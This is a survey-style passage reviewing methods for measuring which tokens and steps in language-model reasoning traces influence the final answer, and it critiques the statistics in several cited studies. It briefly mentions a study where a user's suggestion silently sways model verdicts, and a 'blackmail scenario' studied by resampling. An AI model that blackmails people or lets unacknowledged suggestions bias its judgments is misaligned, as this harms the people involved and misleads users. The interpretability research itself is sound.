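The paper describes the patch as highly effective in flipping the answer, but an effect of 0.5 moves D only halfway between its values in the two runs. If D is 3 in one run and −3 in the other, the patch brings it to 0, which leaves the two answers tied. The patched token also stated the conclusion, so the experiment shows that the answer draws on a conclusion already in the trace, but not that it depends on the reasoning that led to it. The effect was larger when the trace and the answer used the same formatting around the number, which suggests that some of the effect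 was simple copying.

### Estimating the effect of every token at once

Patching every token separately would take one run per token. In *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, Zhao and colleagues therefore used gradients to approximate their scores for necessity and sufficiency. The exact scores are the changes in the correct answer's log-probability when they set the vectors of token i to zero, or patch its vector hᵢ into the last position of a run with no trace. The approximations multiply vectors entry by entry and add up the products:

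necessity ≈ g · hᵢ

sufficiency ≈ g′ · (hᵢ − h_last)

Here g is the gradient at token i in the run with the trace, and g′ and h_last are the gradient and the vector at the final position of the run without it. The program computes the products at every layer and sums them, giving more weight to layers that move the trace's vectors toward the answer. Each measure needs one forward and one backward pass, however long the trace is.

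Zhao and colleagues compared the approximations with the exact interventions on school mathematics, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The overlap between the top 30% of tokens by estimated and by exact score was 0.72 for necessity and 0.68 for sufficiency, where chance would give 0.30. For the top half of the tokens, the overlap was 0.81 for necessity and 0.76 for sufficiency, where chance would give 0.50. The estimates thus close 52% to 62% of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. They find many of the important tokens, but more than a quarter of the tokens in each estimated top 30% are not in the exact top 30%.

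In a second check, on eight traces, they shrank a token's vector at one layer by varying amounts. The median drop in the answer's log-probability stayed within about 10% of the gradient's prediction. This looks better than the overlaps, but individual tokens can have large errors even when the median is close, and the check included only the quarter of cases with the largest effects.

The exact scores are also an imperfect standard. Vectors of zeros never occur in a network's ordinary use, so replacing a vector with zeros may disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to what the vector contained.

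The exact versions of the two scores pick largely different tokens. In one short trace that ends with "$4 × 30 = $120", for example, the estimated necessity was high for the numbers, including the final 120, while the estimated sufficiency was high for words about buying and spending, for currency and for equality.

A likely reason is that the vector at each token also contains the model's prediction of the next token. The vector at the equals sign already contains the prediction 120, so copying it to the end of a prompt with no trace may make the model write 120. If so, high sufficiency partly reflects that the answer was about to appear, regardless of which steps produced it.

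Zhao and colleagues combined the two scores to shorten traces for training. When they kept half of the tokens, the combined score retained 75% of the numbers, compared with 22% for attention rollout. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the shortened traces, its accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 2.4%, compared with 11.9% when they ranked tokens by gradient size alone and 35.1% when they used rollout. Multiplying the gradient by the vector therefore seems to matter. But this tests which tokens make good training text, and a token can be useful for training without having influenced the original answer.

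### Numbers as stored results

Direct edits to the text support the emphasis on numbers, at least in arithmetic. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to multiply numbers digit by digit and to find the path with the largest sum through a grid. On multiplication, a model trained on traces with all the words removed did about as well as one trained on full traces.

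Zhu and colleagues then replaced one number in a trace, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In one multiplication, changing a carry from 2 to 4 raised the next result from 59,451 to 59,471, as the altered carry implied. They conclude that such tokens work like variables in a computer program, which store values for later steps.

The model did not always use the stored value. While multiplying 7,967 by 1,000, it ignored a carry that the researchers had changed from 0 to 9 and copied 7,967, since multiplying by 1 changes nothing. Such shortcuts were the most common reason for a failed edit. Replacing several digit tokens with a single vector barely affected multiplication but lowered accuracy by 9% on one size of grid, where the numbers were larger. Both tasks have a fixed procedure that the model learned from examples, so words may matter more in ordinary reasoning, where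 the model must first choose a procedure.

### Finding a core set of steps

Influence scores can also guide a search for the few steps that a model needs. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) tested five reasoning models on mathematics problems from HARP and MATH-500. They kept only problems that a model solved with its reasoning trace but failed in at least four of five attempts without one.

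They first deleted every step that gave away the answer by itself, then found the shortest opening of the trace from which the model could still answer correctly. Within that opening they looked for a core subsequence, a small set of steps that passes two tests. When forced to answer after only those steps, the model must be right in at least four of five samples. The steps must also form a text that the model finds reasonably likely, which they call attainability:

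attainability = 1 − (PPL(steps) − PPL(full trace)) / (PPL(answer alone) − PPL(full trace))

PPL is perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under the model. It equals 1 when every token is certain. Attainability must be at least 0.8. For example, if the perplexity is 1.5 for the full trace and 11.5 for the bare answer, it must be at most 3.5 for the core. Without this test, a single sentence stating the answer would pass.

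To decide which steps to remove, Nikankin and colleagues computed the influence of each step i on each later step j:

I(i, j) = ‖ ∂(sum of the probabilities of the tokens in j) / ∂(input vectors of the tokens in i) ‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared slopes, so the score is never negative and can't show whether step i made step j more or less likely. A single backward pass for step j gives its scores for all earlier steps.

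The formula also gives more weight to influence on uncertain tokens. When a model chooses between two tokens, the slope of a probability p is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but about 0.01 when p is 99%. A step could therefore supply the number that makes the next calculation almost certain and still get a low score.

The search starts from the last step of the opening and works backward, adding the steps with the most influence on those already included. It stops at the smallest set that passes both tests. It then tries removing each step in that set, from the lowest average influence to the highest, and leaves the step out if the set still passes without it.

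Nikankin and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. In one, another language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, read the trace, picked out the steps that contributed to the answer and ranked them. In the other, the program tried to delete steps in random order. The table shows the average size of the core as a percentage of the opening, so lower is better.

| Problems | Ranking | GPT-OSS-20B | R1-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Qwen-7B | R1-Qwen-14B | OLMo-3-7B |
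|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | Random | 26.2 | 29.7 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 24.1 |
| HARP | Gradient | 23.0 | 26.4 | 27.0 | 28.1 | 26.3 |
| HARP | Judge | 31.7 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 35.3 |
| MATH-500 | Random | 33.4 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 30.0 | 21.8 |
| MATH-500 | Gradient | 30.8 | 22.1 | 23.1 | 27.8 | 18.0 |
| MATH-500 | Judge | 42.5 | 31.4 | 35.0 | 41.6 | 34.1 |

The gradient method gave the smallest core in nine of the ten comparisons, but those cores were only 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points smaller than the ones from random order. For OLMo-3 on HARP, random order gave the smaller core, by 2.2 points, although the paper describes the gradient method's advantage as consistent. The paper's appendix gives 20.1% for what seems to be the same gradient figure, so the OLMo-3 result may be an error in the table.

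The small gap means that the result depends mostly on the repeated deletion tests and only a little on the ranking. Chance may have helped the random search especially, because it tried to delete every step in the opening individually and so had more opportunities to pass by luck. A set of steps that leads to the right answer 60% of the time still passes a four-out-of-five test about one time in three.

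The judge's rankings produced cores 5 to 12 points larger than random order did in every case. All three searches continued until they could not delete any single remaining step, so the same trace can evidently have several cores of different sizes. The model needs each step in a core given the other steps that remain, but it may be able to reach the answer without that step by using a different set of steps.

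The choice of gradient method made little difference. On MATH-500, integrated gradients with five points reduced the core for the 14-billion-parameter model from 27.8% to 26.1%. Nikankin and colleagues also altered one step at a time by deleting it, replacing it with filler text, paraphrasing it or replacing its activations. In the vast majority of cases, these changes did not noticeably affect the model's accuracy, which the team attributes to redundancy in the traces.

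### Predicting importance from activations

Nikankin and colleagues then tested whether a model's activations at a step already indicate how important the step will be. They labeled steps in the core as important and steps dropped in the first stage of the search as removable, and left out the steps in between. They averaged the activations over the tokens in each labeled step and trained a small neural network, or probe, to predict the label from that average. The two labels were equally common, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

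The probes were right at least 80% of the time for every model and both sets of problems. Gemini-2.5-Pro, given the whole trace and asked to classify a step, was right at most 60% of the time. The probes had no information about later text, because the activations at a step depend only on that step and the text before it. When the model processed a step without the problem or the earlier steps, the probes' accuracy fell to between 57% and 76%.

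Gradients from the network helped produce the labels that the probes predicted from the same network's activations, so the result could be circular. Nikankin and colleagues checked for this in two ways. Probes trained on random labels performed at chance, while probes trained on labels from the random-order search, which used no gradients, were right 74.9% to 82.6% of the time. The gradient ranking is therefore not the source of the signal. The second result also suggests that the order of deletion does not determine most of the labels, because a probe could not predict the outcome of a random order.

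Other features of the experiment probably make the probes look better than they are. The task included only the clearest cases at either end. The reported accuracy is the highest test accuracy from 30 rounds of training. The researchers also seem to have split the data by step instead of by problem, so steps from one trace could appear in both the training and test sets. The share of removable steps varied widely between traces, with a standard deviation of 21 to 27 points. A probe that identified the trace could therefore beat chance without detecting anything about the step. This might help explain why probes on a randomly initialized network also beat chance.

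The comparison with the judge is also uneven, since the probes were trained on thousands of labeled examples and the judge was given none. ModernBERT, a text model trained on the same labels with the full context, is a fairer comparison. It did better with context than without it, but still did worse than the probes.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that importance is visible in activations but not in the text, though another of their results complicates this. When one model processed a trace written by a second model, probes on the first model's activations predicted the second model's labels about as well as probes on the second model's own activations. The first model had access only to the text, so the text must contain most of the information. The activations seem to provide that information in a form that a small probe can easily use. Yang and colleagues found a much weaker signal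 when they used probes to rank candidate tokens, but they were predicting changes in the success rate of new continuations, not whether a model could do without a step it had already written.

### High scores on spaces and punctuation

A token can have a high influence score even if its text does not matter. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) studied how a suggestion in the prompt affects a whole response. Two models judged online posts about personal conflicts, with and without a remark from the user that the post's author seemed to be in the wrong. The remark lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. A keyword search found that only 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses acknowledged the remark.

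To locate the effect, Im and colleagues kept a response fixed and compared the next-token probabilities under the two prompts. They trained a small network that adds a correction to each token's vector at a layer near the middle of the model, to bring the probabilities under one prompt closer to those under the other. They then used integrated gradients with 16 points to score each correction by its share of the improvement.

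The scores were tested by removing corrections one at a time, using the five with the largest scores in each response and five random ones. The median rank correlation between a correction's score and the effect of removing it was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. The size of the correction alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so the gradients added useful information, though less for DeepSeek.

This selection makes a high correlation easier to get. If the top five all had larger effects than the random five, but the scores did not predict the order within either group, the expected correlation would still be about 0.76 (assuming all the top scores had the same sign). The results therefore show that the method can distinguish strong corrections from typical ones, but not that it can rank the strong ones.

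Many of the highest scores fell on tokens with little meaning of their own. In Gemma's responses, 29.5% of the four-space indents and 23.1% of the blank-line tokens were in the top 5% of scores. So were 29.5% of the occurrences of "wrong", a word that appears in the question. The pattern is less clear for DeepSeek. Full stops and commas were among the most common high-scoring tokens, but only because they are so common overall. Just 5.3% of the full stops and 4.3% of the commas were in the top 5%, close to the 5% expected by chance.

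The corrections came from a trained add-on, so Im and colleagues also patched the original models' activations. Patching only the whitespace tokens in Gemma removed 11.4% of the difference between the two prompts, measured by KL divergence. Patching these tokens and the question together removed 16.2%, and the equivalent patch in DeepSeek removed 19.3%. These patches had roughly two to eight times as much effect as patching the same number of random tokens. Spaces and punctuation seem to carry some of the suggestion's influence, but more than 80% of the difference remained.

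In one response about a delayed flight, removing the correction at a single indent changed how likely the model was to write that the flight attendants had treated the author unfairly. Deleting the spaces from the text would probably not have the same effect, because the vector at an indent also holds information from earlier text.

### Tracing influence back to the prompt

A reasoning trace comes between the question and the answer, so methods that look for the sources of an answer often find them in the trace. This makes it harder to tell which part of a long document the model used. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan et al., 2026) addresses this problem with FlashTrace, a method that scores the sources of many output tokens together and then follows the importance that falls on reasoning tokens back to earlier text. According to the paper, even one such extra step back made the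 scores agree better with the effects of deletion, and FlashTrace ran more than 130 times as fast as existing methods.

The results depend heavily on the task. Liang and colleagues ran seven methods, including FlashTrace and their own DeltaTrace, on 1,243 examples released with FlashTrace, using Qwen3-8B. They masked prompt tokens in order from highest to lowest score and tracked the probability of a fixed response, which included both the reasoning and the answer. A lower result means the probability fell faster, which indicates a better ranking.

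On HotpotQA, where a model has to combine facts from several passages, FlashTrace scored 0.033 and a simple perturbation method scored 0.133 (lower is better). FlashTrace had little advantage on mathematics problems, where it scored 0.349 and the perturbation method 0.380. DeltaTrace scored 0.232 on the mathematics problems and did better than FlashTrace on 10 of the 13 tasks. The test somewhat favors DeltaTrace, because DeltaTrace divides up the same kind of quantity that the test measures, the drop in a fixed response's log-probability when prompt tokens are masked.

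## Influence guessed from token probabilities or from reading the text

Gradient and activation scores require extra computation on a finished trace. A language model already computes a probability for every token it generates, so a program that saves these probabilities can rank the tokens with almost no extra computation. A person or a second model can also read the trace and pick out the steps that look important. Neither approach changes the text or the network, so only a separate intervention can show whether the rankings reflect influence.

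### Entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about its next token:

H = −Σ p × ln p

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary, and p is the token's probability. After "So long and thanks for", the four words in the earlier example had probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, which gives an entropy of 1.21. If all four were equally likely, the entropy would be 1.39. At a temperature of 0.1, where "all" has a probability of 0.95, the entropy is only 0.19. Entropy describes the position rather than the token the model wrote there, so an unlikely token gets the same score as the most likely token would have.

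Researchers became interested in high-entropy tokens because a model that could continue in several ways may be choosing between several lines of reasoning. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, called these tokens forking tokens. They reported that reinforcement learning on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy improved reasoning about as much as training on all tokens, and sometimes more. This is good evidence that these tokens are useful for training, but the name also implies that replacing one would change the outcome, which high entropy alone doesn't show.

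Suppose a model is equally likely to write "so" or "thus" at one position, and "add" or "multiply" at another. Both positions have an entropy of 0.69 nats, although the choice between "so" and "thus" almost certainly makes no difference. A model that gives "60" a probability of 99.9% after "15 × 4 =" has an entropy of about 0.01 nats at that position, even though the rest of the solution may depend on that number.

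The formula for single-token resampling implies that a token cannot have a large measured effect if the model was nearly certain of it. When the model was less certain, the size of the effect depends on how much the alternative tokens would change what follows. The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that the effect is usually small.

### Substituting the model's second choice

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested entropy directly in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*. (A different Li and colleagues defined Future Attention Influence.) They took a correct solution by Qwen2.5-7B, replaced one token with the model's second most likely choice, and had the model continue by always picking the most likely next token. If the new answer was wrong, they counted the original token as pivotal. They adapted this test from *Enhancing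 Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*.

They then ranked the tokens in 500 solutions by entropy and by two influence scores of their own. For each ranking, they measured recall, the share of pivotal tokens that appear above a given cutoff. Entropy had substantially lower recall than both influence scores at every cutoff.

A perturbation score had the highest recall. To compute it, the program replaces one token with a padding token, which normally just fills empty space, and runs the model again on the otherwise unchanged text. If P is the model's distribution over answer tokens and P(t) is the same distribution after the replacement of token t, then

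perturbation score of t = KL(P ‖ P(t))

For any set of answers, the replacement changes their total probability by at most √(score / 2), so a score of 0.02 means a change of at most 10 percentage points. This limit holds only if the later text stays fixed.

The other score approximates the perturbation score with a single backward pass. A program can't just take the gradient of the KL divergence at the original text. There, the two distributions are identical and the divergence is at its minimum, so every slope is zero. Li and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the input vectors of all the reasoning tokens, compute the divergence between the answer distributions with and without the noise, and take the slopes at that point:

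gradient score of t = |Σₖ eₖ × ∂KL/∂eₖ|

Here e is the input vector of token t. The slopes depend on the noise, so a second run could rank the tokens somewhat differently.

Recall also depended on how the program compared the answers. It was highest when the program compared whole distributions, averaged over the answer's positions, and lowest when it used only the drop in the log-probability of the answer the model had written. Wei and colleagues found instead that log-probability did better than KL divergence for links between steps, but their test itself measured log-probability.

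The substitution test disadvantages entropy because it doesn't account for how likely the second choice was. At "15 × 4 =", the second choice might be a wrong number with a probability of 0.05%. The test inserts it anyway, and if the model carries the error through to its answer, "60" counts as pivotal. Entropy ranks that position near the bottom, and resampling would too. Entropy would probably do better on a test that weighted each substitute by its probability. Still, the result shows that entropy is a poor guide to which written tokens the answer depends on, at least for the mathematics solutions of one 7-billion-parameter model.

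Li and colleagues also used the scores to decide how strongly to reinforce each token during training. The average result on five mathematics benchmarks was 51.3 with ordinary training and 51.1 with random weights. It rose to 52.5 with entropy, 53.2 with the gradient score and 53.7 with the perturbation score. Entropy gave half of the largest gain with almost no extra computation, while the gradient score made training updates take 1.4 times as long and the perturbation score 4.2 times. The comparison is inexact because the entropy method adds a bonus to each token's reward, while the other two redistribute a fixed total.

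### Log-probability

Entropy-based methods favor tokens the model was unsure about. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, argue almost the reverse, that the core of a trace consists of tokens the model was confident about. Their score is the log-probability of the token the model wrote, standardized within the response:

score of t = (ln p(t) − mean) / standard deviation

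Suppose the log-probabilities in a response have a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8. A token with a probability of 99% then scores 0.36, and one with a probability of 5% scores −3.4. No token can score above 0.375, because a log-probability can't exceed zero. High-probability tokens therefore all get nearly the same score, and a passage with a high total is one that contains no surprising tokens.

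Zeng and colleagues found that responses with a larger share of positive scores were more often correct, even when they compared responses to the same problem and controlled for length. To show that the score also works for single tokens, they cite a trace in which the model wrote "Wait" several times. Two early uses scored 0.47 and 0.22 and introduced useful corrections. Two later ones scored −3.87 and −4.13, and the last led to about 700 wasted tokens.

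They also deleted a fifth of the tokens from traces by Qwen3-4B, removed the original answer, and had the model answer again from what was left. They did this separately for the highest-scoring passages, the lowest-scoring ones and random ones. The table shows the drop in correctness, in percentage points, for these deletions and for tests that kept the text but blocked attention to the same kinds of passage.

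| Problems | Intervention | Highest-scoring | Random | Lowest-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Deletion | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| MATH | Blocked attention | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| OlympiadBench | Deletion | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| OlympiadBench | Blocked attention | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Deleting high-scoring passages did only 1.5 points more damage than random deletion on MATH and 1.1 points more on OlympiadBench. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as causal support for the score, and the order is the same in all four rows. But they report no sample sizes or error bars for the test. If they used the 500 problems in MATH-500, a gap of 1.5 points is seven or eight problems.

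More strikingly, the model could lose any of these fifths and still answer almost as well. The traces were evidently very redundant, which makes it hard for any score to do much better than chance on this test. The model also had to answer without further reasoning, which favors passages that state results. A model is usually highly confident when it repeats a number it has already worked out, so such passages would tend to score high.

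The score is especially unreliable for expressions of doubt. When Zeng and colleagues used log-probability to shorten traces for training, the filter removed over 90% of markers such as "Wait" and "Actually", and training on the shortened traces failed. They concluded that valuable corrections and pointless repetition have overlapping log-probabilities, so no threshold can separate them. The four uses of "Wait" in their example were unusually easy to separate.

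### Banning tokens during decoding

Another signal is the loss at each token during distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's token probabilities. The loss measures how far their probabilities differ. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied tokens whose loss stayed high after training had leveled off. These tokens made up about 18% of a typical response, and most were mathematical symbols, formatting, digits, and words such as "So" and "Wait".

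Jiang and colleagues tested whether the student needed these tokens by banning 200 of them, one at a time. A ban sets the token's score to minus infinity at every position, so the model can never write it. They measured accuracy on MATH-500 and on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Without a ban, the student scored about 75% on each. Seven bans lowered accuracy by at least one point on MATH-500, and three different bans did so on IFEval. Each of these drops was statistically significant when considered individually. No ban significantly raised accuracy.

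Chance alone could produce numbers like these, since 200 tests at the 5% level should yield about ten false positives on each benchmark. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that no single result remains significant after correction for multiple tests. The tokens that seemed to matter for mathematics included "certain" and "strategic", but also "tech" and "arms".

They rely instead on the direction of the ten results. All ten bans lowered accuracy. If each ban were equally likely to raise or lower accuracy, all ten results would go in the same direction with a probability of about 0.002. That calculation treats the results as independent. If the researchers compared every ban with the same baseline run, a baseline score that was slightly high by chance would have shifted all ten differences towards lower accuracy.

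The results for digits are also puzzling. According to the paper, all ten digits were among the banned tokens, and Qwen models write numbers one digit at a time. A student that can't write "1" should fail most problems whose answer contains a 1, yet no digit is among the seven tokens that mattered on MATH-500. Either the bans didn't work as described or the list of banned tokens differed from the one reported.

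Jiang and colleagues also compared the effect of each ban with the token's entropy, frequency and loss. No correlation exceeded 0.075 in absolute value, and they concluded that a token's importance is unrelated to these signals. This is weak evidence, because the correlations would also be close to zero if most of the measured effects were noise. A ban also applies to every occurrence of a token and leaves the model free to use a synonym, so even a clear result would show only whether the model can do without the token, not how much one occurrence of it influenced a trace.

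### Judges and critics

One can also try to identify the important steps by reading the trace. Du and colleagues tested how well language models do this, using the consequential steps they had found by resampling as the correct answers. The judges were four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Each judge received the question, the reference answer, the full response and one step from it, and rated the step's advantage on a scale from −1 to 1. It could therefore see what the step had led to, but not what the model might have written instead.

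Du and colleagues also fine-tuned the same four models as critics. At each point in a response, a critic predicts the probability that the response will reach its final answer. It estimates a step's advantage as the difference between two neighboring predictions. They trained the critics on 80% of the data for five mathematics benchmarks and tested them on the remaining 20% and on a sixth benchmark, AMC 23.

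Accuracy would be a poor measure here because only about 2% of the steps were consequential, so a judge that labeled every step inconsequential would be right about 98% of the time. Du and colleagues instead ranked the steps by predicted importance and used precision and recall. Precision is the share of selected steps that are consequential, and recall is the share of consequential steps that are selected. Selecting more steps down the ranking raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes the whole ranking in one number.

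For example, suppose 2 of 100 steps are consequential and a critic ranks them first and fourth. Precision is 1.0 when only the top step is selected and 0.5 when the top four are, so the area under the precision-recall curve is about 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.02, the share of steps that are consequential.

Even a perfect judge could not reach 1 in practice, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts and some are wrong. To estimate the best achievable score, Du and colleagues split the 50 rollouts at each step into two halves. They estimated advantages from one half and scored them, as if they were a judge's predictions, against labels made from the other half. The resulting split-half noise ceiling was about 0.6. They also computed a more optimistic ceiling using labels made from all the rollouts.

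The split-half ceiling is probably too low, because the estimates that stand in for a perfect judge are noisy. The difference between two success rates of around 50%, each based on 25 rollouts, has a standard error of 0.14. A judge using the true advantages would score higher. Some critics slightly exceeded the ceiling when Du and colleagues looked only at the highest-ranked steps.

The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, had an area of 0.065, about one-ninth of the ceiling. On AMC 23, its area was one-sixth of the ceiling. Larger judges did better than smaller ones, and the smallest was close to chance. Du and colleagues also had the judges estimate the probability of the final answer before and after each step, and took the difference as the step's influence. With this method, even the largest judge was at about chance. Errors in the two estimates could easily be larger than the change produced by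 an ordinary step.

Fine-tuning helped the critics much more on incorrect responses than on correct ones. On incorrect responses, they reached an area of 0.28 to 0.30, about half the ceiling. On correct responses, they reached only 0.065 to 0.10, against ceilings of 0.51 to 0.64. The gap was even wider among the 0.5% of steps that the critics ranked highest. In incorrect responses, 55% to 60% of those steps were consequential, close to the ceiling of about 61%. In correct responses, only 8% to 16% were, against a ceiling of 72%.

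### Why errors are easier to spot

In incorrect responses, the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer. A critic can easily recognize that step without understanding the reasoning, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut may inflate the results.

A reader who has the reference answer can also sometimes find a mistake in the text, for example by checking a sum and locating the line where it went wrong. A correct response may have no such line. A step there is consequential because the model would often have written something worse in its place, and the trace doesn't record those alternatives. The two similar self-checks in the geometry trace are an example.

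Another experiment supports the idea of a shortcut. Du and colleagues repeated the test, but labeled steps by whether they changed the chance of a correct answer rather than the chance of the model's final answer. The critics did worse overall, but relative to chance they now did at least as well on correct responses as on incorrect ones.

One reason may be that stating a wrong answer often has little effect on the chance of a correct one. Suppose a model's reasoning has gone wrong, leaving a 20% chance that it answers 17 and a 2% chance that it answers correctly. When it writes "the answer is 17", the chance of 17 rises by about 80 points, but the chance of a correct answer falls by only 2 points. This easily recognized step therefore counts as consequential under the original labels but not under the new ones.

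The critics also did poorly on responses written in reasoning mode, where consequential steps are even rarer. Their area was between 0.037 and 0.066, compared with a ceiling of about 0.3. The longer traces give a reader more context for each step, but this evidently did not make up for the rarity of consequential steps.

Du and colleagues suggest that the text of a correct response may contain little usable information about which steps mattered, partly because larger critics did hardly better than small ones. But the information may be there, and the critics may not have learned to use it. Nikankin and colleagues' judge also did poorly, although their probes suggested that the text held most of the information. However, their labels marked steps the model needed when it had to answer, and these may be easier to recognize than steps that changed the direction of the reasoning.

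## Why measures of influence disagree

Two measures of influence can rank the steps of one trace differently even when both are accurate. A small invented example shows how.

A model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 200 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. It first writes a plan to count the multiples of 2 and of 5, correct for those counted twice, and subtract the total from 200. It then calculates 100 + 40 − 20 = 120 and 200 − 120 = 80. Next it restates the result, "So 80 numbers are left", and finally it remarks that this is fewer than half. Without the plan, the model often counts the multiples of 10 twice and answers 60.

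The table gives the chance that the model answers 80 (all figures are invented).

| Text so far | Model continues freely | Model must answer at once |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Plan added | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Calculation added | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Restatement added | 0.90 | 0.90 |

An experimenter can also delete one step from the finished trace and force an answer. With the full trace, the chance of 80 is 0.90. It stays at 0.90 without the plan, and falls to 0.88 without the calculation or 0.85 without the restatement. Deleting the calculation and the restatement together lowers it to 0.15. (That is slightly above the 0.10 for the plan alone because the closing remark is still there and rules out some answers.)

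These figures give each step three scores.

| Step | Resampling | Forced answer | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Calculation | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Restatement | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The plan gets all the credit under resampling, and the calculation gets nearly all of it under forced answers. Under leave-one-out, no step gets more than 0.05.

Resampling and forced answers score the plan differently because they measure different outcomes. The plan makes 80 the likely final answer but contains no part of the result. Leave-one-out measures only direct effects, so it misses the plan's effect through the calculation, which stays in the trace when the plan is removed. The calculation also scores low on leave-one-out, because the restatement still contains the number 80.

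The same causes may explain part of the weak correlation that Bogdan and colleagues found between attention suppression and resampling on real traces.

### Steps that can replace each other

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) illustrates redundancy with the film review "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." Deleting any one adjective would not change a model's verdict that the review is positive, even though the verdict depends on the adjectives.

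Reasoning traces have a lot of this redundancy. Zhai and colleagues deleted single steps from correct traces by four reasoning models and counted a step as critical if deleting it changed the answer. Only 80 of 8,507 steps were critical on MATH-500, and 125 of 3,042 on GSM8K. They conclude that more than 90% of individual steps are dispensable. This holds for steps deleted one at a time, but it doesn't mean a model could do without 90% of them together. Any single step in the invented trace can be deleted without losing the answer, but deleting two usually loses it.

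Another of their tests kept only one part of each trace. A judge model that read just the last 5% of a QwQ-32B trace always found the correct answer, presumably because the ending states it. QwQ-32B itself could often answer correctly after its first step. If either end of a trace is enough to get the answer, deleting one step from the middle can have little effect on that answer.

Resampling has a similar problem because a model can write a removed idea again later, as Macar and colleagues found in the blackmail scenario.

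### Steps that matter only together

Two steps can also interact in the opposite way, so that an outcome occurs only if both go wrong. A different Shah (2026) studied this problem in *Causal Agent Replay*, using AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions such as looking up an order and issuing a refund. To test the method on a case with a known answer, Shah built a simulated three-step run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The third step has no effect.

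The paper's figures imply that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when the simulation redraws it. The chance of failure is therefore 0.09 if the simulation redraws both steps, 0.30 if it keeps one bad step and redraws the other, and 1 if it keeps both bad steps. Together, the two bad steps raise the chance of failure by 0.91.

How much of that total effect is due to each step depends on whether the other step stays wrong or is redrawn. If the other step stays wrong, redrawing a step lowers the chance of failure from 1 to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. The effects of the two steps then add up to 1.40, which is more than the total. If the simulation redraws the other step as well, keeping a step wrong raises the chance of failure only from 0.09 to 0.30, an effect of 0.21. The sum is then 0.42, which is less than the total.

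The Shapley value, from game theory, averages over these cases. Imagine adding the steps one at a time in some order and recording how much the outcome changes when each step joins. A step's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S with i) − v(S))

Here n is the number of steps, S is a set of steps that doesn't include i, |S| is its size, and v is the outcome when only the steps in a given set are present. The sum covers every such S. The factor in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the steps in S come before i.

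In the planted failure, each bad step contributes 0.21 if it is added before the other and 0.70 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.455. Shah's program estimated the values from random orders and got 0.44 and 0.45 for the two bad steps and about zero for the third step. The estimates added up to 0.909, very close to the true total.

Shapley's rule is the only way of assigning credit that has all four properties listed in *Compositional RL* (2026): the credit adds up to the total effect, interchangeable parts get equal credit, a part that never changes the outcome gets none, and a part's credit for the sum of two outcomes is the sum of its credit for each.

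The advantage scores used by Du and colleagues also add up to the total change, but they are calculated only for the order in which the model wrote the steps. In the planted failure, the earlier bad step would score 0.21 and the later one 0.70, although their roles are identical. These scores are reasonable for finding where the outcome became likely but misleading for dividing responsibility between the steps.

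Shah's simpler method also makes irrelevant early steps seem to matter. It redraws one step and everything after it, including the decisive later step, and compares the new outcomes with the original run. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect is significantly different from zero, but with enough rollouts, a late step with a tiny effect would also pass that test. Advantage avoids the problem with early steps by comparing rollouts from just before a step with rollouts from just after it.

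### What Shapley values leave unsolved

Shapley values also divide credit between redundant steps. In the invented trace, suppose the plan and the closing remark are always kept, so only the calculation and the restatement share credit. The calculation contributes 0.70 if it is added first (0.85 − 0.15) and 0.02 if it is added second (0.90 − 0.88), so its Shapley value is the average, 0.36. The restatement's value is 0.39. The two values add up to 0.75, the full effect of adding both steps (0.90 − 0.15), whereas their leave-one-out scores add up to 0.07. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves a similar result for groups of identical solutions sampled from a model. Shapley values divide a group's value equally among its members, while leave-one-out can give them too little credit.

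But the restatement gets slightly more credit than the calculation it copied. The outcomes came from forcing the model to answer from an edited trace, so averaging them can't show that the model needed the calculation to write "80". Shapley values account for interaction between steps, but when they are computed from direct effects, they don't measure total effects.

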